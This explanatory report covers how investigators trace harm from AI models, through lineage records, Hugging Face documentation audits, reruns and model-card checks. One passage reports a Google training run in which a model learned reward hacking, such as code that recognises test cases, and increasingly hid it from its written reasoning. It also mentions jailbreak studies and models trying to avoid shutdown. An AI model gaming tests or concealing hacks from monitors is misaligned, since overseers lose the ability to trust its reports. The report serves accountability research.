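In the loan example, the team trained version 15 on May 20 using a supplier's file that recorded which past borrowers had repaid. The file included 1,000 borrowers over sixty and marked 300 of them as having defaulted. The supplier had marked 200 of these by mistake, counting pension payments that arrived a few days late as defaults. In July the supplier corrected the 200 entries and saved the file under the same name, so when the investigator follows the link in October, it opens the corrected file instead of the one used in training.

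| What the lender kept in May | What the investigator finds in October | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The address | A file with the right name, the right columns and 1,000 borrowers over sixty, of whom 100 defaulted | Probably, and wrongly, that the training data were sound |
| The address and a full content hash | The same file, whose hash doesn't match | The file has changed, but not how |
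| A copy of the data and its hash | 300 defaults among the 1,000 borrowers | The model learned from a default rate of 30% when the true rate was 10% |

A pointer that still works can be worse than a broken one, because a missing file would at least have prompted someone to ask the supplier about it. MLflow's digest would not reveal the correction either if the lender had logged only a description of the file, because the correction did not change the name, source or columns.

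The stored copy is the best evidence, but it takes up space, and a team that retrains every week on a large dataset may not want to keep fifty-two copies a year. Some storage systems save space by storing each piece of data under its own hash and keeping only one copy of identical pieces. A changed file gets a new address, and the old version stays at its original address. Teams sometimes have other reasons for not keeping data, including privacy duties to delete it. Some records are gone, like the datasets of books that OpenAI deleted.

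If a team can't keep a copy of the data, it could keep the hash and summary figures, such as the number of rows and the default rate in each age group. In the loan case, one line recording that 30% of borrowers over sixty had defaulted would have shown the investigator what to ask the supplier.

### Data mixtures and human feedback

If the team combined several datasets, a list of their versions also needs to show how much of each was used in training. Suppose the lender trained on a million application forms and 10,000 officers' notes, and the script drew a million examples, half from each. On average, each form would be used 0.5 times and each note 50 times. If an engineer changed the split to 90% forms and 10% notes, those figures would become 0.9 and 10. The two models could behave quite differently even though their lineage records list the same dataset names and hashes.

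The proportions are usually settings in the code, so a thorough log will include them. Filters that remove near-identical text, or text that a classifier labels unsafe, can take out much of a dataset, so the investigator would also need each filter's version and ideally the examples it removed.

Human-feedback data are harder to trace because they begin with people's judgements. In the usual method, annotators choose the better of two answers to the same question. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the finished chatbot flatters its users, the cause could be the annotators' preferences, their instructions, the reward model, or the mix of questions they saw. A record that lists only "preference data, version 3" doesn't show which. The investigator would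 need both answers to each question, the choice between them, the version of the model that wrote them, the annotators' instructions and the exact reward model. Vonderhaar and colleagues include the annotator and date of each label in their list, which would also help, though a team might have to replace names with codes to protect the annotators.

Public documents seldom go into this much detail. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists the data for the later stages of training as vetted examples of instructions and responses, human preference data, data on using tools and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. It also mentions deduplication and filtering for safety and quality. An investigator could learn from the card what kinds of data Google used, but could not identify a dataset version.

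The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives Google credit for naming the web crawlers that collect its data and explaining how websites can opt out. This information is useful to website owners, but it doesn't show which pages were used to train which model.

### Measurements from Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, is the largest public source of evidence on how well people document lineage. Each model there can have a model card and machine-readable fields for the base model (Hugging Face's term for a parent) and the training datasets. The model's owner usually fills these in by hand.

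In July 2024, Stalnaker collected the records of 760,460 models and examined 175,000 datasets for *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, aiming to draw a lineage graph of the whole site that linked each model to the ones built on it. In 34,159 cases, the dataset that a model's owner had named did not match any public dataset on the site, and in 2,501 cases the named base model did not match any known model. The owners may have deleted the items or made them private, the items may never have been on Hugging Face, or somebody may have mistyped the name.

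Other links were ambiguous. In 16,477 cases, owners named a base model without saying whose it was. "Roberta-base", the name in the lender's record, usually means a well-known model from Facebook AI, but Stalnaker found 39 others with the same name. More than 5,600 models shared the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2". Hugging Face gives every model a unique identifier that would remove the ambiguity, but Stalnaker found no owner who used one to refer to a base model or dataset. The study also found 596 renamed models, and often the only way to match an old name with a new one was to follow the website's redirect.

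Some entries were impossible or ambiguous. In 675 cases, a model's owner had listed it as its own parent. In another 1,416, a model appeared in the field for datasets, which could be a mistake or mean that the owner had trained on that model's outputs. The site had no standard way to record whether one model was a fine-tuned version of another, a compressed copy of it or a model trained on its outputs. The difference can have legal consequences. Stalnaker notes that Meta's Llama 3 licence allowed fine-tuning but prohibited using the model's outputs to train a competitor.

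These errors matter more because lineages are long. Stalnaker examined 53,151 chains running from an original model to a final descendant, which contained 6.2 models on average and 40 at most. As a rough illustration, a chain of six models has five links, and if each link independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the whole chain would be correct only 59% of the time. In 43,507 of the chains, or about four in five, the owner of the last model owned none of the others, so an investigator would have to ask other owners for their records.

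Stalnaker's explanation for the errors is convincing. In ordinary software, a program needs the components on its list to run, so a wrong name causes a failure and somebody fixes it. A model works just as well when its card names the wrong parent, so nobody finds out until they need the information, which could be during an investigation.

Dataset documentation has similar gaps. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impacts and limitations, made up the smallest share of the text, at 2.1%. Someone tracing a harmful model has to examine the datasets its developers chose, even if those are poorly documented.

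It is unclear how far these figures apply to a bank or a hospital. Hugging Face contains many hobby projects and abandoned experiments, and a company with a managed registry may do better. But companies also download models from the site and inherit the gaps in their records. Even popular models can be poorly documented. One of OpenAI's image models had more than 5.8 million downloads, but its card was almost empty apart from some settings and software versions. The Hugging Face figures probably understate the problem too, because a parent that nobody declared is missing from the graph.

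### Inferring a missing parent from weights or outputs

When the records don't name a parent, an investigator can compare the model's weights with those of a suspected parent. Fine-tuning generally changes each weight only a little, while two models trained from different random starting weights end up with very different weights, even if they learn from the same data. One simple measure is the size of the difference between the two models' weights divided by the size of the suspected parent's weights.

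Suppose a suspected parent has the weights 0.50, -0.20 and 0.80, and the model under investigation has 0.51, -0.20 and 0.79. The difference between the two weight vectors is about 1.5% of the length of the parent's vector. For an unrelated model with the weights -0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, it would be about 138%. Real models have millions or billions of weights, so a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

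An investigator who finds a close match could still mistake a sibling for a parent, because two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other. The measure is the same in both directions apart from a small change of scale, so the investigator needs dates to show which model came first. Someone who wants to hide the connection can also defeat a simple comparison by rearranging a network's internal units without changing its behaviour. If the developer only trained on another model's outputs, the two models' weights may not resemble each other at all.

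An outsider who can't get the weights can ask both models the same questions and count how often they give the same unusual answers. This is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text will give some of the same answers without being related.

Error rates become important when the investigator has no particular parent model in mind. A test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce about 760 false parents if run against all 760,460 models in Stalnaker's collection. If the real parent was a private model, every match would be false. The method is much more useful for checking a parent that someone has already named, such as the lender's "roberta-base", than for searching a whole website.

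### A training fault that Google found and measured

Sometimes the cause is in how training rewarded the model rather than in what went into it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was supposed to apply to the model's actions but accidentally also applied to its written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer.

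The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way sometimes learn reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers often discover this by reading the model's reasoning, which may spell out the plan.

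The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google describes the run as small and "not part of any production model", so the fault was not in Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google went back to the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If hacking increased as much as the suspicious features did, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

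Google also had a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, although there were only two runs and they may have differed in other ways. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

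An ordinary experiment log could have given the opposite impression. If the team had tracked only how often the reasoning mentioned hacking, the chart would have shown a 61% improvement. A lineage record with the right code, data and parent model would not have corrected this. To make the finding, an investigator would need:

- the version of the scoring code, and a record of which parts of the model's text it could see
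- samples of both the reasoning and the final solutions from several points in the run, or checkpoints that could produce new ones
- the rules or classifier that decided what counted as a hack and what counted as a mention of one
- the same material from a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning

Of these items, teams are most likely to throw away the second. A reinforcement-learning run can produce an enormous amount of text, and teams have little everyday reason to keep it once the model is finished. Google could analyse an existing run only because enough of it remained.

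Researchers are also trying to measure such effects more generally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If the framework proves reliable, an investigator with good records might be able to say how much a particular reward contributed to a harmful behavior.

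An outsider can't yet do that for Google's run. The passage that Cheng quotes gives percentages but omits the model's name, the number of solutions Google examined and how the penalty came to reach the reasoning. It also leaves out who noticed the mistake and how long after the run.

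## Re-running the model to test a suspected cause

The lineage graph for version 15 gives the investigator a suspected cause, the supplier's file that wrongly marked 200 pensioners as having defaulted. But version 15 was also trained on loan officers' notes and started from the weights of "roberta-base", and either could have led it to give older applicants low scores. The lineage record establishes that the file was used in training, but not that the model would have behaved differently without it.

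Testing a suspected cause requires re-running the model or its training. Re-evaluating the saved weights on new cases takes the fewest resources. Replaying the harmful request usually takes more, because it requires the surrounding service as well as the model. Retraining with the suspected data or setting changed takes the most.

### Re-evaluating the saved weights

Suppose the investigator loads version 15 in October and scores 2,000 past applications from people over sixty. The model approves 61% of them. Changing the age on every form to 40 raises the figure to 63%, while changing "pension" to "salary" throughout raises it to 76%. So the model reacts much more to pension income than to age, which fits the supplier's mistake. But this result fits equally well with the parent model having learned from its own training text to associate pensions with money trouble.

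This test requires the weights that the service used, but not the training data. Teams often quantize a model before putting it into service, storing each weight less precisely to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the quantized copy keeps the original's name even though its results can differ, especially near a decision boundary. For the lender, the results are especially likely to differ for applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off.

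An outsider who can reach the model only through a provider's service can test only the version running that day. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to the earlier version. A regulator who ran the test at the end of those three months would have badly misjudged the model people were using at the start.

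### Replaying the harmful request

A replay runs the original input through the original model version with the original settings. For the June 11 applicant, the result should match the logged score to several decimal places. If the log contains 0.58 and the replay gives 0.71, the investigator is probably using the wrong version, input or preprocessing code, and needs to fix the mismatch before testing any theory about the cause.

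Once the replay works, the investigator can change one thing at a time. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a version of this for language models. The researchers give a model a question and several pieces of information, then remove one piece, keep everything else fixed and collect four new answers. If the answers change, the original answer depended on that piece.

Re-running the model with one suspected cause removed can miss a cause when either of two would have been enough by itself. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage, and both its system prompt and a retrieved document promoted that product, so that either was enough to produce the recommendation. Removing only one would leave the recommendation unchanged, so the test would appear to rule out both. The investigator would have to remove them together.

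### Why identical requests can get different answers

The same request often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the service always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and so should give the same answer each time.

Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

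*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes variation in a model's answers to changes in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers for each request. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Engineers had often blamed the variation on processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order.

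Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The difference is harmless here, but it could matter a great deal in an investigation. If a harmful sentence appeared in eight of 1,000 answers, an investigator would need about 370 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a few replays without it are weak evidence that a complaint was false.

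The laboratory then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the deterministic version, and 42 with an improved deterministic version.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed this mode could force a whole batch onto slower code and cut the batch's throughput by 56%. That may be why, as of January, companies mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification rather than serving customers.

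In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since removed most of the slowdown. They keep the fast code and hold constant only the values that determine which piece of it runs. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. They also found that changing only the load on an ordinary SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

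These fixes help with future incidents more than past ones. An investigator who turns on a deterministic mode in October will get a repeatable answer, but it may not be the answer that a server without that mode gave in June. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can also change answers, particularly in models that reason at length, where a small rounding difference early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

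### Retraining with the suspected cause changed

Retraining is the most direct way to find out what the model would have been like without the suspected cause. The investigator corrects the 200 entries, changes nothing else, trains a new model and scores the same 2,000 applications. Suppose the new model approves 66% of them instead of 61%. The correction may have caused the increase, but two training runs can differ by that much by chance.

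In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much identically configured runs vary. They tested billion-parameter models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and recorded how often each prompt worked on each model. They then calculated the correlation between the results for pairs of models, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In their study, a seed is a number that fixes a run's starting weights and data order.

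| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, followed by separate rounds of safety training | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the seed made the runs only slightly more alike, so an investigator can't remove the variation that way. Averages were unreliable too. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model trained on each, the result reversed the ranking given by the full set of models 23.4% of the time. Training three base models per dataset reduced the typical error in a dataset's average from 3.44 percentage points to 1.99.

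Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies, from 2021 and 2022, with similar results. Models that differed only in their random seeds had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions and on measures of bias. None of those studies included a model trained to refuse requests.

The investigator therefore needs several runs on each version of the file. If five models trained on the May file approved between 59% and 63% of the older applicants, and five trained on the corrected file approved between 73% and 77%, the wrong entries would almost certainly account for most of the gap.

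Repeated runs are more practical for the lender than for the developer of a large model, because version 15 started from an existing model and the investigator has to repeat only the fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues also found much less variation when they repeated only the later training, though they measured responses to jailbreaks, and loan scores may behave differently. Repeating the pretraining of a large model takes far more computing. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that each took about 15,000 hours on A100 chips. At that rate, three runs with the suspected data and three without would take 90,000 hours, for a model a tenth the size of many in commercial use.

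### Whether a rerun can replace a missing log

Variation between runs is also why Cesarano and Monperrus treat the log as the only authoritative account of a model's training. They go too far in calling training inherently non-reproducible, because engineers can make it repeatable if they plan for it.

During training, many processors add their contributions to the same total, and the fastest method adds them in whatever order they arrive. Software can impose a fixed order instead. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, report that this reduces throughput by up to 37.9% in one widely used routine, and they made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. They also report that training is increasingly expected to give exactly the same result each time as standard practice in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a very large Chinese model, describes deterministic code built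 partly to make training reproducible, "with minimal performance overhead".

Building such code is not the same as training a very large model twice and getting identical weights. The clearest demonstrations of exact retraining involve smaller models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) compared hashes of the weights to confirm that small medical models were identical when retrained.

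A re-run can reproduce the original training exactly only if the team used deterministic settings the first time. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that a deterministic mode made fine-tuning exactly repeatable with no added overhead, but that training diverged from the ordinary mode almost immediately. Turning the mode on later therefore won't recreate a run made without it.

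If the team did use it, a rerun can sometimes recover a missing record. Suppose the lender's log recorded everything except which of two cleaned versions of the application data the script had read. The investigator could train once on each, using the same hardware and software, and see which run reproduced the hash of version 15. This is a narrow exception to Cesarano and Monperrus's claim, since it works only when almost everything else is known. If the team had kept no log, there would be too many combinations of data, settings and software to try.

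For an ordinary run, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking whether a model falls within the range of results from repeated runs. A model far outside the range would be evidence that the log was wrong, but one inside it would show only that the log was plausible, because a somewhat different dataset might produce much the same range.

### Comparing checkpoints

If the investigator can't afford to retrain the model, they can get some of the same evidence by scoring the 2,000 applications with each saved checkpoint and looking for the point where approvals of older applicants began to fall. If the team had trained on the officers' notes first and the repayment history afterwards, a fall that began only after the switch would suggest that the repayment history was responsible. If the script had mixed the two throughout, the investigator would learn little from the comparison about which one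 was responsible.

An investigator can also resume training from a checkpoint saved just before the suspected data came in, with the data in some runs and without it in others. Even a short final stretch of training can matter. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which copies of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their text, yet refused differently after identical safety training.

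### Attributing behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution estimates the result of retraining without doing it. The best-known method, influence functions, starts from the finished model. It calculates how the weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the output in question. Researchers can then rank the examples by their estimated effect. The exact calculation requires too much computation for a large language model, so they use approximations.

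If the 200 wrongly marked borrowers ranked near the top for the June 11 refusal, the investigator would have good reason to retrain without them, but the ranking would not prove that they caused the refusal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of large language models in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

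*Under the Influence* (2026) raises the further problem that an example can score highly because of a feature that happens to occur alongside the relevant one. The pension borrowers might rank highly because the June 11 applicant also had a pension, even if the supplier had marked every one correctly.

Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore those that don't. The lender and its data supplier would both have a motive to do this, so a regulator would be wise to make each name its methods before it sees any results.

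*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that one way to check an attribution method is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and see whether the method predicts their outputs. This requires much of the computation that attribution was supposed to avoid, but the lender's model is small enough to make it practical.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators should treat attribution results as indicators rather than automatic proof of a cause. Yet in their financial-advice case, they rate the provider's conclusion as high confidence even though it is based on attribution. Given the more recent evidence, that rating seems too high unless the provider also retrained the model without the corrupted examples.

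### How much storage the weights and checkpoints need

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes when each is stored in two bytes, as is common for running models. To resume training exactly from a checkpoint, a team also needs the optimizer state, the running averages that the training procedure uses to decide how to adjust each weight. The widely used Adam method keeps two averages per weight, while Muon, which DeepSeek used for most of its V4 model, keeps one.

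Training often keeps a more precise copy of the weights as well, at four bytes each, as jianyuh (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Infra*, notes of DeepSeek's model. If the averages also take four bytes each, the totals are:

| What the team keeps | Bytes per weight | One checkpoint | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for running the model | 2 | 140 GB | 14 TB |
| Precise weights and Muon's average | 8 | 560 GB | 56 TB |
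| Precise weights and Adam's two averages | 12 | 840 GB | 84 TB |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the final weights would cost about $34 a year to store and the 84 terabytes about $20,000. The lender would need much less storage, because RoBERTa-base has about 125 million weights and 100 complete checkpoints with Adam's averages would take up about 150 gigabytes. These figures leave out the training data, which the investigator would also need for retraining.

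### Commitments to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from then on, which could matter if one of them did harm inside the company. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that these steps went beyond any seen from other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

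Anthropic's reasons for saving model weights were the safety risks of models that try to avoid being shut down, some users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. It did not mention investigating harm, but an investigator with access to the weights could re-evaluate a retired model, and could attempt a replay if the prompts, settings and serving software had also survived. Anthropic did not promise to keep intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state or training data, or to give outside investigators access to the weights.

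## Finding out what the developer knew before release

Suppose the repeated training runs show that the 200 wrong entries account for most of version 15's low approval rate among older applicants. The lender may still answer that nobody knew about the problem when the model went live on June 10. The investigator can check this by comparing the evaluation log with the model card, which shows only what the lender chose to publish. The evaluation log is the team's internal record of the tests it ran on its models, with their dates, settings and results. If the testing software writes the log automatically, it can show every test, including those with embarrassing results.

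### Comparing the evaluation log with the model card

The comparison has five steps:

1. List every test in the evaluation log, including tests on models that the team never released.
2. List every test in the card, along with any that the card mentions without giving results.
3. Put the tests in date order, and mark the dates of the card and the release.
4. Note the exact version or checkpoint that each test used, and whether the product's filters and other settings were in place.
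5. Collect earlier copies of the card from the developer's files, the hosting site's version history or a web archive, and date each change.

Suppose the lender published its card for version 15 on June 8, and the investigator ends up with this table:

| Test | Date | Model tested | Result in the log | In the card of June 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for all applicants | May 22 | Checkpoint after the second of three passes | 89% | Yes, as version 15's accuracy |
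| Approval rate by sex | May 27 | Version 15 | 75% of men, 74% of women | Yes |
| Approval rate by age | May 27 | Version 15 | 62% over sixty, 79% under | No |
| Approval rate by age, leaving out pensioners | June 16 | Version 15 | 77% over sixty, 79% under | No |

The third row is the most important because it shows that the lender had the age result two weeks before the release, so it can't say that it never looked. The team also ran both group tests on the same day and published only the reassuring one, which makes an innocent oversight less likely. The June 16 test pointed to pension income as the cause. It came too late to have informed the release, but it would matter if the lender later considered using version 15 again. The 89% accuracy in the card is for a checkpoint that the lender never used to score customers.

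Suppose that on June 20 someone at the lender added a line to the card warning that the model may be less accurate for people with pension income. An investigator who read only the October copy could conclude that the lender had given this warning from the start.

The log may be incomplete, since an engineer may have run a test on a laptop and never recorded it. A logged result also doesn't show that anyone read it. If the software produced 400 scores overnight, the age result could have gone unnoticed. A message in which an engineer discussed the 62% figure would be much better evidence of knowledge than the figure alone.

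A developer may also know about failed training runs and leave them out of the card. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that a recipe (a fixed procedure for fine-tuning a model) that fails with probability β needs 1/(1 − β) runs on average to produce a model that passes. If three out of four of the lender's runs missed its minimum accuracy, it would need four runs on average to get one acceptable model. A customer who planned to retrain the model would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from a card that gave only the successful model's score. The paper proposes that cards report how many runs missed a stated bar. It also allows a separate bar for each group of people, so that a run fails if it misses any of them.

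### When the tested model differs from the released one

Developers have published test results from checkpoints they didn't release. The best-documented case is o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In the web version of its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, a near-final one and the one it released on December 5. It ran its ordinary safety tests on the released checkpoint. It used the near-final one for external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for its preparedness tests, which look for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

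OpenAI's release of the model depended on the preparedness tests, because its rules allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI said the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later training had mostly improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. This may well be right, but a model that follows instructions better may also do better on a test of dangerous abilities, so an investigator would want to see what OpenAI checked before reaching that conclusion.

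The PDF that OpenAI issued under the same date doesn't contain this explanation and warns only that the performance of the model in use "may vary slightly". In December 2024, thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint and that he was not sure why the company hadn't communicated this better. On December 11, thezvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and two days later had received no substantive answer. OpenAI therefore seems to have added the explanation to the web page later, but the page is still dated December 5. An investigator who trusted that date would think readers had the explanation on the day of the release.

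thezvi also went too far in the other direction. The post treats the tests on disallowed content as results for the older checkpoint, but OpenAI's later explanation places them on the released one, and the scores are the same in both versions of the card. Without a list of which test used which checkpoint, even a careful reader had to guess.

Both versions of the card mention that the US and UK government safety institutes tested a version of o1 before its release, but neither gives the results. The second step of the comparison is meant to catch entries like this, because the investigator can then ask for both sets of test results.

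Later cards have been clearer about which checkpoints were tested. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and that all the other tests used the final model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that all its evaluations used a near-final checkpoint, so the card contains no test of the exact model that xAI released.

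A developer can test the right weights under conditions that differ from those in the product. OpenAI ran the disallowed-content tests for its *GPT-5.6* card without the safeguards that surround the model in use. It also chose deliberately difficult cases and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A bad score in such a test is evidence that OpenAI knew how the model behaved by itself, but not that it expected users to see the same behaviour, because a filter might have blocked it.

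Cards for newer models often include scores for older ones, which can also mislead an investigator. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, the comparison scores come from the latest versions of the earlier models and may differ from those published at launch. The original card is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released one of those models. OpenAI also published a separate card, *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for a later update to GPT-5.6, so the model's name alone may not identify the right card.

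### Audits of model cards on Hugging Face

If the fault lies in a parent model the team downloaded, that model's card may be the only available account of what its makers knew. Several audits have measured how much information these cards contain.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covers all 55,280 models that were on Hugging Face on July 4, 2022. Only 39.62% of them had a card with any text. In a random sample of 378 cards that the researchers sorted by hand, only one (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats and recommendations. In 31% of the cards, the section on intended use had a heading but no text.

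In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards from October 2022 and used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

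An investigator would most like to read the evaluation and limitations sections, but even among the most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had either. Training software routinely calculates scores, so most of these developers probably had test results and didn't write them up.

Automation explains some of the pattern. Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. More recently, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that about half of the cards it sampled used a template that automatically fills in training settings, such as the learning rate. When these audits were done, however, a person still had to describe what could go wrong.

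In the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The models dated from 2021 and 2022, and the cards went up in November 2022. An investigator could easily mistake these cards for evidence of what the developers knew at release, but they show what someone else was able to find out later. An investigator therefore needs to check who wrote a card and when its first version appeared before treating anything in it as the developer's own knowledge.

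*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026, and found a model card for 99.6% of them and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. The earlier figure of 39.62% covers every model on the site, including abandoned experiments, so the difference between it and 99.6% doesn't measure progress. Models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads in 2022.

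Chae and colleagues also tested whether popular models have deeper documentation by comparing each model's downloads with the number of words related to safety and governance in its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in word count, so an investigator can't assume that a widely used model has a thorough card. The developer's identity was a better guide, and cards from Meta and Google used more of these words than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and colleagues found that the top 100 cards were 2.73 times as long as the average card, but they compared popular models with the whole site, while all 500 models in the newer study were popular.

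A keyword count doesn't measure accuracy, since it would give the same score to "We found no harmful bias", "we did not test for harmful bias" and "harmful bias is severe in this model". Chae and colleagues similarly complain that the cards often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or an observed failure. Such a warning is weak evidence that the developer knew of a specific problem, because the developer could equally have copied it from another card.

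### Audits of frontier developers

Frontier developers' system cards can be very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 frontier cards from nine laboratories, puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. The cards' contents also vary a lot, so an investigator can't tell from a card's title what it should have contained. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* notes that one organisation may use "system card" for a description of an application, and another for a report on a family of models, their tests, their safeguards and the decision to release them.

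*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), is the broadest audit of the companies. It scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each has disclosed about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can build on. Seven of the companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

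The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the index covered xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

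The results on risk testing are the most useful to an investigator. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

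The other nine companies may also have tested their models for risks before release. A company misses this indicator if it ran no tests, but also if it ran them and published the results late or not at all. A company that withheld its results may have known about the danger, whereas one that ran no tests may have been careless. The index can't distinguish between these cases because it measures only disclosure. Telling them apart would require the companies' evaluation logs.

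All 13 companies publish a change log for their models, which helps to date changes. But six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so it may be difficult to match a log entry to a particular model.

The researchers also found that public statements are easy to overlook. For the six companies that sent no report, both the team and an AI agent searched for disclosures. For the average company, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators, and the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. An investigator should expect to miss disclosures too, and should ask a developer to point to any disclosure of a risk before claiming that the developer never disclosed it.

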